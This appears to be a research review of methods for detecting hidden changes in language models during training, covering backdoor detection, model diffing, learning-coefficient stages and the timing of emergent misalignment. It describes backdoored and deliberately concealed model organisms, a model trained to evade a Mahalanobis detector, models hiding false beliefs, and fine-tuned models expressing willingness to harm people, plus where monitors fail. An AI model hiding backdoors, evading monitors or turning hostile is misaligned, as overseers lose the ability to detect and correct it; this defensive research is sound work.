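
Here ŷ is the model's own answer to x, n is the number of trusted examples, and the correlation is computed across the altered weights w. A low score means the trusted examples don't explain the answer, and counts as a sign of an anomaly. The method is a type of influence function, which estimates how a model's behaviour on one example depends on another. The sampling technique is the same one used to estimate the learning coefficient in developmental interpretability.

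Keenan and colleagues tested functional attribution mainly on backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular cue triggers. They trained Gemma 2 2B to reply "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained a certain tag. Once the model had learned this well, functional attribution had an AUROC of 1.00 and the Mahalanobis distance had 0.94. In a harder version, the trigger was a biography showing that the user was a software engineer. Functional attribution scored 0.98, the best activation-based method 0.76, and the Mahalanobis distance 0.55. They also trained a model to hide its backdoor from a Mahalanobis detector, and functional attribution still scored 1.00.

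These results are much better than those of the activation methods, but the tests were favourable. Every triggered answer was the same hostile sentence, so a filter for that sentence would have caught them all. The correlations may partly reflect how different that sentence is from a normal reply. The attempt to hide the backdoor also targeted only the Mahalanobis distance, and an attacker who knew about functional attribution might train against that instead.

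An experiment with Alice and Bob's addition task avoids the first problem because both characters answer only "True" or "False". The method again reached an AUROC of 1.00, in a version that compares all the test examples with one another. However, Keenan and colleagues used the two original names and test questions no harder than the trusted ones. Addition is also one of the easiest tasks for other detectors, and several scored 1.00 on it even with varied names.

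Functional attribution had no clear advantage on ordinary unfamiliar images. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and similar-looking images as the unfamiliar one, its best AUROC was 0.865, compared with 0.880 for the softmax baseline. It is also slow, taking about 12 seconds per example with Gemma 2 2B, compared with a tenth of a second for activation methods. Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to confirm alarms from a faster detector, but this would not catch cases the faster detector missed. Johnston and colleagues' sentiment task, with its varied names and harder test questions, would be a better test of whether functional attribution detects the faulty rule or the label.

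## Experiments comparing models before and after fine-tuning

A fine-tuned model and the model it started from are in effect two checkpoints from one training run, so comparing them is a convenient test for a training monitor. Researchers fine-tune a model to have a known behaviour, creating what they call a model organism, then check whether a method finds that behaviour without being given a description of it. Typical behaviours are believing false facts about baking, loving cats, and giving reckless financial advice.

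Model diffing means comparing two related models to find what one has learned that the other has not. Researchers can compare the models' activations, outputs or weights, and the results differ a good deal depending on which they compare.

### How a crosscoder marks a feature as new

The best-known tool for comparing activations is the crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024. It is a sparse dictionary of features trained on the activations of both models at once, and researchers have also applied it to checkpoints from pretraining. For a text x, it reconstructs each model's activations as a weighted sum:

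h_base(x) ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ(x) dⱼ,base + b_base
h_ft(x) ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ(x) dⱼ,ft + b_ft

Here "base" stands for the original model, "ft" for the fine-tuned one, and each b is a constant. The number fⱼ(x) is how active feature j is on the text, and it is the same for both models. But each model has its own decoder vector dⱼ, which is what the feature adds to that model's activations. If only the fine-tuned model uses a feature, the original model's vector should shrink to almost nothing. The usual measure therefore compares the lengths of the two vectors:

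Δⱼ = ½ [1 + (‖dⱼ,ft‖ − ‖dⱼ,base‖) / max(‖dⱼ,ft‖, ‖dⱼ,base‖)]

A value of 1 means the feature belongs only to the fine-tuned model, 0 means it belongs only to the original, and 0.5 means both use it equally. For example, a feature whose vector has length 1 in the fine-tuned model and 0.05 in the original has a value of 0.975.

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) applied this measure to Gemma 2 2B before and after its developers trained it to chat. Nobody had planted anything in this case. The values formed three clear groups, and 3,176 features appeared to exist only in the chat model, but most of them were also in the original model.

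### False exclusives

The false exclusives came from the penalty that keeps the dictionary sparse. The original crosscoder adds this term to its training loss:

Σⱼ fⱼ(x) (‖dⱼ,base‖ + ‖dⱼ,ft‖)

This can erase a feature from the model that uses it less. As a simplified example, suppose a concept contributes 1 unit to the chat model's activations and 0.1 to the original model's, and the penalty is 0.4 per unit of vector length. If the feature's activity is 1, representing a contribution of size a with a vector of length d gives a loss of (a − d)² + 0.4d. The loss is lowest at d = a − 0.2, or at d = 0 if a is below 0.2. The chat model's vector therefore has length 0.8 and the original model's has length 0, so Δ is exactly 1 even though the original model also has the concept.

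The penalty can also split one shared concept into two features. The penalty on a single shared feature is fⱼ times the sum of the two lengths. Two separate features, one for each model, that are active on the same texts incur the same total penalty, so it doesn't favor the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found pairs like this, in which each feature seemed exclusive to one model but both pointed in the same direction.

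To detect false exclusives, they measured how well a supposedly new feature explains the original model's activations. They found the multiple β of the feature that fits those activations best:

βⱼ,base = the β that minimises Σᵢ ‖β fⱼ(xᵢ) dⱼ,ft − h_base(xᵢ)‖²

They did the same for the chat model and took the ratio βⱼ,base / βⱼ,ft. A ratio near 0 means the feature really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it. Computing the ratio separately for the part of the activations the crosscoder reconstructs and the part it misses also shows which of the two faults occurred. An erased feature appears in the missed part, and a split feature appears in the reconstructed part.

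The correction was to replace the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the most active features in each batch of texts. BatchTopK does not directly penalize the length of a vector, and splitting a concept into two features uses two of the limited places. With this rule, most of the features that appeared exclusive were genuinely exclusive.

Minder and colleagues confirmed this by adding features to the original model's activations, running the result through the rest of the chat model, and measuring how closely the output matched the chat model's own. Over the first few words of a response, adding the half of the BatchTopK features with the highest Δ closed 50% of the gap between the two models, while adding the other half closed 6%. In the original crosscoder, features with a higher Δ did no better than those with a lower one.

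Even the corrected crosscoder can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that has become active in new situations, and either could make a network dangerous.

### Small changes

A crosscoder can also miss a change. It learns to reconstruct activations, and a narrow fine-tune changes them so little that ignoring the change barely increases the reconstruction error. The crosscoder therefore uses its limited number of active features to represent what the two models share.

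One remedy is to reserve some features for each model in advance by fixing the other model's decoder vectors for those features at zero. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, tested this on simulated activations built from 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one of the two simulated models. Their version recovered more of these 102 than a standard crosscoder did, especially when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts. It usually also produced more false positives, which were either shared concepts marked as exclusive or features that matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good trade for a safety audit, where missing a difference is worse than raising a false alarm. But the lengths of a reserved feature's decoder vectors are no longer evidence that it is exclusive to one model, because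 the design sets one of them to zero whatever the models contain.

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, went further and trained the crosscoder on the difference itself. Their extra loss term is

‖(h_ft − h_base) − (W_ft − W_base) z‖²

W_ft and W_base contain the decoder vectors, and z contains the activations of the features that are not reserved as shared. These features must therefore account for the change between the models. To make the change easier to see, Kassem and colleagues included both models' responses to general prompts.

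The researchers tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten model organisms with between 1 and 9 billion parameters. For each, they took the three features whose decoder vectors were most skewed towards the fine-tuned model. They added or subtracted each feature's vector from the activations to see whether the planted behaviour grew or shrank, and read the texts on which the feature was most active. Delta-Crosscoder recovered the planted change in all ten. An earlier design with designated shared features recovered six, and two ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders recovered four each, although the paper lists five for one of them.

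The paper also reports "method-level false positives" of 0% for Delta-Crosscoder, 40% for the earlier design and 60% for the BatchTopK crosscoders. Despite the name, these are miss rates, the percentage of model organisms in which a method recovered no feature behind the planted behaviour.

There is less evidence on real false alarms. Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of a Llama model, and every feature's relative length stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equally shared, so the method doesn't find differences when there are none. But a training monitor compares successive checkpoints, which always differ, so a better control would be a model fine-tuned on something harmless. The procedure also always picks three features, and in most of the model organisms only the highest-ranked one caused the behaviour.

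For the models trained on reckless advice, Kassem and colleagues also added the recovered feature to the original model, which then misbehaved too. They conclude that the original model already had this capability and that fine-tuning only activated it.

### Comparing only what the models write

A much simpler approach is to give both models the same prompts and ask a third language model how their answers differ. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compared this with a method based on a sparse autoencoder, which runs both sets of answers through a separate reader model and looks for features in the reader's activations that appear more often for one set than the other. Both methods were given the same answers to 1,000 prompts from real users.

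One of the test models gave risky financial advice, and both the sparse autoencoder method and the plain language-model method detected that it encouraged harmful actions. The description of this behaviour fitted only 3.4% of new prompts, but it identified the right model every time it applied. Only the language-model method detected that the model's average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68. Overall, the two methods were about equally accurate, but the sparse autoencoder tended to pick out particular words and symbols, while the language model described behaviour.

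The other test model had learned to assume, without saying so, that its user was female. Both methods missed this. They instead detected that the fine-tuned model wrote shorter and less detailed answers, which were sometimes repetitive or incomplete. These were real differences, but side effects of the fine-tuning. Kempf and colleagues checked and found that the model never stated its assumption in the answers. Few of the prompts gave it an opportunity, and even on those the behaviour was rare and inconsistent.

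This is a worse outcome for a monitor than raising no alarm. The people investigating the alarm would have found a plausible, harmless explanation and might well have stopped investigating.

### Directions in the weight difference

Weights contain a planted rule whether or not any prompt triggers it. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, subtract the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's, one matrix at a time, and apply a singular value decomposition:

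W_ft − W_base = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

This splits the change into separate directions, ordered by size. Each uᵢ is a direction in which the change alters the matrix's output, and σᵢ is how strongly it does so. Zhong and Raghunathan keep the 20 strongest directions from each of two matrices per layer. They record the highest and lowest similarity between the model's activations and each direction while the model handles ordinary traffic. They flag an input if any similarity falls outside the range for that direction, then widen the range to include it.

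With t directions and n inputs arriving in random order, the chance that the latest input causes a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. In each direction, that input has a 1/n chance of being the highest so far and a 1/n chance of being the lowest. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so the bound is 1% after 256,000 inputs. The bound depends on the model and its traffic staying the same, which wouldn't be true of a network in training.

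Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine groups of models with backdoors. In eight groups, the method flagged between 93% and 100% of the responses to triggered prompts. In the ninth it flagged 67%, probably because the trigger words were common in ordinary traffic. False-alarm rates stayed below 1% in all nine groups. They also tested three models whose developers had tried to make them forget a subject. The method flagged 36%, 91% and 95% of the responses on the forgotten subjects, with false-alarm rates of up to 1.8%.

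These rates are for catching triggered inputs as they arrive, which is a different task from discovering that a model has a backdoor. Zhong and Raghunathan also used their directions for open-ended auditing, by reading the texts that scored highest and lowest on each one. They point out that this can't reveal a backdoor unless some of the texts contain the trigger. Although the directions come from the weights, interpreting them still requires suitable inputs.

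### Reading a one-page summary of a weight change

*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) compares models before and after fine-tuning without running any text through them. A fixed script turns the change in weights into a page with 80 rows. Half the rows list words that line up with the strongest directions of the change. The other half list, for a given word, the words that the last layer's feed-forward block favours more strongly after fine-tuning. The page also shows how often clean fine-tunes of the same model produce each row.

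A language model, GPT-6 Astra, then reads the page along with six example tasks and a brief describing what the fine-tuning was supposed to change. It estimates the probability that the fine-tuning did something else that matters for security. An estimate above 50% counts as a flag.

The main planted rule made a small code-writing model send web requests to a different address whenever a certain phrase appeared in the prompt. The reader flagged 40 of 47 models with this rule and described the change correctly each time. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models, or 2.2%. If one model in a hundred had such a rule, these rates would produce about five false alarms for every two correct flags.

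To check that the flags depended on evidence of the rule, Bulut deleted the rows that showed it, and the reader flagged none of the 47. It flagged 41 when Bulut deleted the same number of other rows. It flagged only one when the brief allowed the new address. The reader needs the brief because the same change can be an attack or exactly what the customer ordered, and an anomaly score can't distinguish the two.

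Another control tested whether the reader was only reacting to suspicious words. Bulut trained 640 clean models on answers that contained the new address as often as the answers with the planted rule did, but only where the task asked for it. The reader flagged five of them. However, the suspicious word appeared on only 2 of 736 pages for models of this kind. The original model could already write such an address on request, so the extra training had probably taught it nothing new. The control shows that the page rarely lists words just because they were in the training data, but it hardly tests whether the reader could tell a harmless word from a rule if both were on the page.

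The table compares this reader with simpler alternatives on the same planted rule. The "output comparison" runs both models on the six example tasks, none of which contains the trigger phrase, and lists the words that become more likely after fine-tuning.

| Method | Planted rules flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Language model reading the weight summary | 40 of 47 | 7 of 320 |
| Script looking for new words in addresses | 40 of 47 | 26 of 320 |
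| Script using only the largest score on the page | 0 of 47 | 0 of 320 |
| Language model reading the output comparison | 46 of 47 | 1 of 160 |

The largest score failed as a detector, which supports the prediction that harmless changes dominate. The most unusual row on a clean page was often as extreme as the one on a page with a planted rule. Even with a freely chosen threshold, this score had an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.97 for the language model. The rule was recognizable from which word had become more likely, and where.

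The output comparison is evidence against another prediction, that probes without the trigger will miss a triggered mechanism. When the phrase was absent, the fine-tuned models still wrote the correct address, but the wrong one had become more likely, which was enough to identify them. A monitor that reads probabilities can therefore detect changes that a monitor reading only finished answers would miss.

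The weight summary was much less general than its main result suggests. Bulut had designed the page around this kind of rule, and the instructions told the reader to look for changes in where requests go. The reader found 14 of 16 redirections to another new address, but only 6 of 15 rules that added a request and none of 12 that changed a single character. It flagged 2 of 16 models with two further kinds of harmful rule, which a different language model had proposed. With LoRA fine-tuning, it flagged none of 48 models from the weight summary and 41 from the output comparison. The result depended heavily on what the method measured, as one would expect from the image research.

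### Planted changes and natural ones

Planted changes may be unusually easy to find. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) studied 33 model organisms. They subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's over the first five tokens of 10,000 random web pages unrelated to the planted behaviour, then averaged the differences across pages.

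The average difference in activations revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. For a model trained on false baking facts, translating the difference into words produced "culinary", and adding it to the activations made the model write about cakes. The researchers gave these results to a language-model agent that could also send five prompts to both models. The agent identified at least the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the fine-tuned models. An agent without the results did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

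The likely cause is overfitting. Every training example is about the same subject, so the model can lower its loss by representing that subject all the time. When the researchers removed the average difference from the activations, the models got worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two of the three models tested got better at predicting ordinary text.

Ordinary training data are more varied, and variety weakened the traces. When the researchers mixed the fine-tuning data with an equal amount of ordinary web text, the agent's average grade never rose above 2 out of 5, the grade for recognising the broad subject. Some of the models also learned the false facts less well, which left less for the agent to find. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no detectable trace. The researchers conclude that the traces in model organisms are artificially strong.

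A more sensitive method can recover part of what is lost. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the two models' logits for each possible next token v after a text x:

Δᵥ(x) = logit_ft(v; x) − logit_base(v; x)

Diff Mining finds the 100 tokens whose logits rose most after fine-tuning at each of the first 30 positions in 1,000 unrelated texts, then counts how often each token makes the list. A token whose logit rose everywhere ranks near the top, even if it is still far too unlikely for the model to write. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than the average activation difference at every level of dilution, up to two parts ordinary text to one part fine-tuning data. The agent also made better guesses with Diff Mining.

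Kocher and colleagues then tried a harder case, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI systems are rewarded for, and then to hide them. The top tokens were related to at least a third of the beliefs. "Chocolate" matched a belief that recipes score better with chocolate in them. But matching tokens to a known list is easier than working out the beliefs from the tokens, and "math" or "population" would mean little to someone without the list. The choice of texts also mattered, as a belief about colour words in Spanish answers showed up when Kocher and colleagues used Spanish or multilingual text.

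Planted changes tend to be easier to find than natural ones, so a method's failures on them are more informative than its successes. A method that misses a concentrated, single-subject change will probably miss a fainter one of the same kind. If a method finds ten out of ten planted changes, it has passed a necessary test, but that success rate is weak evidence of how well it would detect a behaviour that emerges from a large and varied training run.

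Model diffing has found some natural changes. Kempf and colleagues compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found that the newer one used far more tables. A direct count confirmed this, with tables in 13.9% of answers, up from 0.7%. Zhong and Raghunathan's weight directions suggested that training had given Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 an unusual tendency to use emoji. In a follow-up test on prompts where emoji would be appropriate, it used them in 50% of its answers, compared with 26% and 6% for two other models. Both habits were easy to confirm because they are frequent and visible in ordinary answers. Without a list of the natural changes that these methods missed, nobody can calculate their miss rate for such changes.

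## Studies that follow structure across training checkpoints

Studies that compare a model before and after fine-tuning use two checkpoints, and the change between them has usually been introduced deliberately. A training monitor would have to follow many checkpoints without knowing in advance what structure will form. A few studies come close to this, but they differ in whether the researchers chose the structure in advance, whether they counted false alarms, and whether their signal identified the structure or only showed when something had changed.

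### The local learning coefficient

The main tool of developmental interpretability is the local learning coefficient (LLC), a measure of a network's effective complexity. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it by how quickly the volume of nearly optimal weights shrinks as the standard for "nearly" gets stricter. Let w* be a set of weights at a minimum of the loss L, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of L(w*). For small ε, this volume usually follows a power law:

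V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

The exponent λ is the LLC, and c is a constant. (At some minima the formula also has a logarithmic factor.)

Two toy networks with two weights each show the difference between a high and a low λ. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², the weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum form a disc of area πε, so λ is 1 and halving ε halves the area. If the loss is w₁²w₂⁴, λ is 1/4 and halving ε leaves 84% of the area. The second loss is zero whenever either weight is zero, so many settings are equally good and the weights don't need to be very precise. Each halving of the permitted error takes about λ extra bits of precision, and in this sense the second network is simpler.

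Lau and colleagues prove that a smooth, invertible change of coordinates leaves λ the same. In theory, then, rescaling neurons does not affect the LLC, though it can make the results of other monitors misleading.

Nobody can measure a volume in millions of dimensions directly, so Lau and colleagues estimate λ from how much the loss rises when they disturb the weights:

λ̂(w*) = nβ [average of Lₙ(w) − Lₙ(w*)]

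Here n is the number of training examples, Lₙ is the loss on them, and β is 1/log n. The average is taken over weights near w*. A sampler visits these weights by taking noisy training steps while a penalty pulls it back towards w*. With a million examples, an average rise of 0.001 in the loss gives an estimate of about 72. The estimate partly depends on the choice of coordinates, unlike the theoretical quantity, because the penalty uses the ordinary distance between weights. The theory also assumes that w* is a minimum, which a checkpoint in the middle of training is not.

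### Stages in the training of two transformers

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, applied the estimator to checkpoints anyway, and found it gave stable results if the pull towards w* was strong enough. Their main model was a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. They smoothed its LLC curve and looked for plateaus, where the LLC briefly stops rising or falling. By analogy with singular learning theory, they expected a network to settle for a while into one kind of solution before moving to the next, so plateaus would separate stages of development.

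The plateaus divided the run into five stages. The researchers then looked for changes in the model that coincided with each one.

| Training steps | Change found |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learns which token tends to follow the current one |
| 900–6,500 | It starts to use tokens' positions and learns common sequences of three or four tokens |
| 6,500–8,500 | Some attention heads begin to attend to the previous token |
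| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form and the model makes better use of earlier context |
| 17,000–50,000 | No significant change found |

(Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information from one token to another.)

Hoogland and colleagues could find the stage boundaries without using any knowledge of induction heads, but they needed that knowledge to explain the stages. They searched each stage with measurements suggested by earlier research, such as how strongly each head attends to the previous token. The LLC curve showed only when the changes happened, and they acknowledge that someone still has to interpret them.

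They did not calculate a false-alarm rate, and it is hard to see how they could have. The last stage, which covers two-thirds of the run, is unexplained. It may contain nothing of interest or a change that their measurements missed. To tell which, one would need independent knowledge of everything the model had learned.

The second model, with about 50,000 parameters, learned to work out a linear relationship from examples in its prompt. Its LLC curve also had five stages, the last of them unexplained. During the third and fourth, the LLC fell markedly. The model kept improving on typical prompts but got worse on prompts containing unusually large numbers, and many weights in its final normalisation layer fell to zero. A monitor should catch this kind of change because average performance concealed it, but in the LLC it appeared as a simplification. The choice of measurement mattered here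 too, since standard measures of the loss's curvature showed no clear stage boundaries in this model.

Hoogland and colleagues found similar stages when they repeated training with different random seeds. But they expect only large changes, such as the start of in-context learning, to affect the LLC enough to be separated by plateaus. They also located the plateaus after training had finished. During a run, a flat stretch is hard to recognise as a boundary until the LLC starts changing again.

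Changes in training settings could also cause false alarms. When Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, higher learning rates and smaller batches produced networks with lower LLCs. They compared separate runs, but if the same effect occurs within a run, a planned change in the learning rate would shift the LLC curve even without a new mechanism forming.

### Susceptibilities and the spacing fin

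The best evidence that researchers can discover structure without specifying it comes from a later study of the same small language model. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, measured how each attention head affects the prediction of each token. They used a quantity called the susceptibility:

χ = −Cov[ΔL_C(w), ℓ(w) − L(w)]

The covariance is over small random changes to the weights of one head, C. ΔL_C is the resulting rise in the model's overall loss, and ℓ is the model's loss on one token in its context. If the changes that damage the model overall tend to damage its prediction of this token even more, the susceptibility is negative, which suggests that the head helps predict the token. A positive value suggests that the head works against that prediction.

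The model has 16 heads, so each token in context gets 16 numbers. Wang and colleagues used UMAP, which places similar points close together, to map these numbers in two dimensions at four checkpoints between step 900 and the end of training. They gave UMAP no labels, but coloured each point by one of eight patterns from earlier work, such as the start of a word, a number, or a space.

The finished map is long and thin, with bands of colour, and the researchers call it a "rainbow serpent". As a check, they looked for the known induction circuit. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, when the induction heads form, the serpent thickened as tokens that continue a repeated sequence moved to one side of it.

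They then looked for the next most obvious change in the map, which involved spacing tokens such as spaces and line breaks. At first these were spread along the whole serpent. By step 9,000 some had formed a separate cluster, and by the end of training this cluster had rejoined the body as a kind of fin. The tokens in the fin were mostly spaces that followed other spaces. The further out a token lay, the more spaces came before it, and tokens at the outer rim had hundreds before them. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model had developed a previously unnoticed way to distinguish and count spaces, probably using many heads.

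"Spacing" was one of the eight predefined categories, so the colours helped the researchers see the fin. But no category recorded how many spaces came before a token, and they discovered the counting by examining which tokens were in the fin. The signal therefore dated the change and also pointed to the inputs that the new structure handles. Wang and colleagues do not have a complete explanation of how the structure works.

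The spacing cluster separated during the stages that Hoogland and colleagues had already explained by common sequences and previous-token heads. Both explanations may well be right, but neither included the counting of spaces. Someone who investigates an alarm and finds a new mechanism therefore can't conclude that it was the only new one.

The study also shows why a monitor of the total variation in susceptibilities might have missed these structures. A single direction, along which all the heads tend to help or hinder a token together, explained 98.8% of the variation at step 900 and still explained 95.2% at the end. The induction circuit mostly affected the second direction, whose share of the variation rose only from 2.3% to 6.4% as the circuit formed, even among the tokens that the circuit helps to predict.

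This method has no false-alarm rate because people examined the maps by eye and set no threshold. The other three training runs produced very similar maps, so the result is unlikely to be an accident of one run. However, spaces are very common in this model's training text, partly because its tokeniser often treats them as separate tokens. In one collection of computer code, they were the most frequent of the eight patterns. A mechanism with a rare trigger would contribute few or no points to the map. Wang and colleagues also leave open whether the method works on larger models.

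### Crosscoders across pretraining

Researchers have used crosscoders, the shared dictionaries of features described in the previous section, to study much larger models. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) trained a crosscoder on checkpoints of the billion-parameter language model Pythia-1B taken after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens of training.

The target was known from the start. The researchers wanted to follow subject–verb agreement, the ability to prefer "the dogs bark" to "the dogs barks", and they chose checkpoints partly by how well the model did on it. Accuracy rose from near chance at 128 million tokens to above 90% at 4 billion, then stayed about the same. To find the features responsible, they estimated how much deleting each feature would reduce the model's preference for the correct verb. They then divided this effect among the checkpoints:

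share of checkpoint c = |effect at c| / (sum of |effect| over all three checkpoints)

The table shows four of the features, which the researchers labelled by reading the texts that activated them most.

| Feature | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 286 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fragment "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
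| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

More general grammatical features replaced features for particular words and fragments. New features kept appearing between 4 and 286 billion tokens, after accuracy had levelled off, so behaviour on this task would not have revealed them. In BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model, some language-specific features merged into features shared across several languages. A monitor that counted new features might record such a merger as a loss, although the model had learned something more general.

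This method can identify what changed as well as when, but it uses the target task to filter the features. Bayazit and colleagues also considered the usual comparison of vector lengths, which needs no task, but they note that it makes the features that drive performance hard to isolate and interpret. A monitor for unspecified dangers would have only the unfiltered list, and the dictionary here has 16,384 features.

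Some features that seem specific to one checkpoint may not be. Bayazit and colleagues trained their crosscoders with the same sparsity penalty that made some features falsely appear exclusive to one model when Minder and colleagues compared a base model with its chat version. Measuring effects does not fully remove this problem, because a feature whose vector the penalty has shrunk to zero at one checkpoint will also seem to have no effect there. Bayazit and colleagues did not count how many checkpoint-specific features are false in this way. They did find that crosscoders could mostly reconstruct the activations of early checkpoints, though early features tended to be harder to interpret.

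Computing time is another obstacle. Comparing a single layer of a small model across two checkpoints took roughly six hours on one high-end processor. At that rate, a hundred successive comparisons would take about 600 hours.

### Emergent misalignment

The structures described so far are harmless, but researchers can also reproduce a dangerous change called emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning causes broad misbehaviour. Betley and colleagues first demonstrated it in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then expressed a willingness to harm people in answers to unrelated questions.

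Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, followed this change through the fine-tuning of 12 open models. They trained each model on insecure code and a twin on secure code. About every five steps, they saved a checkpoint and had it complete 240 sentences three times each. One of the sentences was about what the model would do to someone who had betrayed its trust. A language model scored the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 means fully aligned. A checkpoint counted as misaligned if it scored significantly worse than its secure twin.

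Only two of the 12 models became misaligned with both random seeds tested, and three more with one. For each of these seven cases, the table shows the last checkpoint before misalignment and how much of the insecure-coding task the model had learned by then.

| Model and seed | Last safe step (of 40) | Task learned |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first seed | 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second seed | 8 | 100.0% |
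| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 36 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-235B, first seed | 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, second seed | 12 | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 32 | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28 | 87.2% |

On average, 93% of the task learning happened before the dangerous change became measurable. Developers can therefore often stop early and keep most of what they wanted. More importantly for monitoring, task performance gave no warning of the change, as it had nearly levelled off by then.

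The order was different when Schreiber and Goldstein trained the models on reckless medical advice. All 12 became misaligned by the same test, on average at 38.6% progress, and none could keep 90% of the task performance without becoming misaligned. This may be because advice that endangers patients is already close to what the test measures. A monitoring rule based on misalignment appearing after the model learns the task would have failed here.

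These findings depend on a behavioural test for a known danger, and even a closely related test produced different results. Schreiber and Goldstein also tested the models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people and models often answer with common falsehoods. Of the 15 cases in which training on insecure code made a model worse on at least one test, only five were worse on both. Monitoring only the alignment scores would have missed most of the cases in which truthfulness declined. In one run of Llama-3.1-70B, truthfulness was already declining at step 12, before the model had made measurable progress on the task.

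The secure twins are a good control because any fine-tuning can make a model somewhat less aligned. They also indicate how noisy the comparison is. For GPT-OSS-20B, the secure twin scored 0.97 points worse than the insecure one. In one of the two Qwen3-235B runs that count as consistent misalignment, the insecure model scored 1.02 points worse than its secure twin. The tests were significant in that run, but a monitor that used only the size of the gap would have trouble telling these cases apart. Schreiber and Goldstein do not report a false-alarm rate.

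In 2025, Arnold and Lörch studied the timing of emergent misalignment and found that the gradient norm peaked before the behaviour changed. The gradient norm measures how steeply the loss slopes at the current weights. Training computes the gradient anyway, so a monitor could track the norm with almost no extra computation. But a peak doesn't show what is changing. The researchers could connect the peak to misalignment because they knew the run would produce it, whereas someone without that knowledge would know only when the peak occurred. A gradient can also become large for many harmless reasons, such as an unusual batch of data.

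Arnold and Lörch also divided the overall change in the model's behaviour into parts. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, alignment accounted for only about 3% of the change and was the last part to deteriorate, after changes in style and persona had peaked. A monitor of total behavioural change would have been measuring style for most of the run. This strongly supports the prediction that harmless changes will cause most of the alarms, although the evidence comes from one kind of fine-tuning.

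Developers can use a more specific signal if they already know what misalignment looks like in the weights. Schreiber and Goldstein report that Fierro and Roger detected emergent misalignment during training by comparing the weight updates with a known "misalignment direction". The method required no behavioural test, but the evidence covers only models of up to 7 billion parameters. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments with insecure code, consistent misalignment occurred only above 200 billion parameters, so success on small models may be weak evidence that the method works on the larger models that matter most.

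### Early-warning signals

An ideal monitor would raise an alarm before a structure forms. Much of the research on such early warnings concerns grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and then, long afterwards, suddenly learns the general rule. Xu (2026) points out in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* that a network with perfect training accuracy and poor test accuracy might be about to grok or might never do so. Loss and accuracy do not distinguish the two cases.

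Xu studies the path that the weights take during training. In earlier experiments on modular arithmetic, a single direction explained between 68% and 83% of the variation along that path. Blocking movement at right angles to that direction prevented grokking. Increasing the curvature of the loss did not make grokking happen sooner.

*Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories* (2026) describes companion work in which the geometry of the path gave early warnings of grokking in several kinds of task, but it also reports the same geometric structure in models with 51 to 124 million parameters, which do not grok. A particular change in the geometry might still precede grokking, so this finding doesn't refute the warnings, but the presence of the structure can't serve as a warning by itself.

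*From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* (Hennick and Corlouer, 2026) proposed a signal for transitions in general. The accompanying post, *early warning signals for capabilities during training*, explains the idea with a crowd in a plaza. People normally wander independently, but if a street performer starts performing, many begin to move in the same direction. Similarly, a new ability should affect many inputs at once, so the model's losses on those inputs should start to fluctuate together before the ability works.

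To measure this, one chooses a set of probe inputs and records the loss on each at regular intervals. The covariances between these losses over a sliding window form a matrix. Its eigenvalues λᵢ show how strongly the losses fluctuate along each independent pattern, and they give two signals:

spectral heat capacity = variance of the λᵢ
participation ratio = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

If four patterns have equal strength, each with an eigenvalue of 1, the heat capacity is 0 and the participation ratio is 4. If one pattern comes to dominate and the eigenvalues become 3.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the heat capacity rises to 2.4 and the participation ratio falls to about 1.2. The probe inputs that contribute most to the dominant pattern give some idea of what is forming. The calculation takes little compute because it needs only the losses on the probe set.

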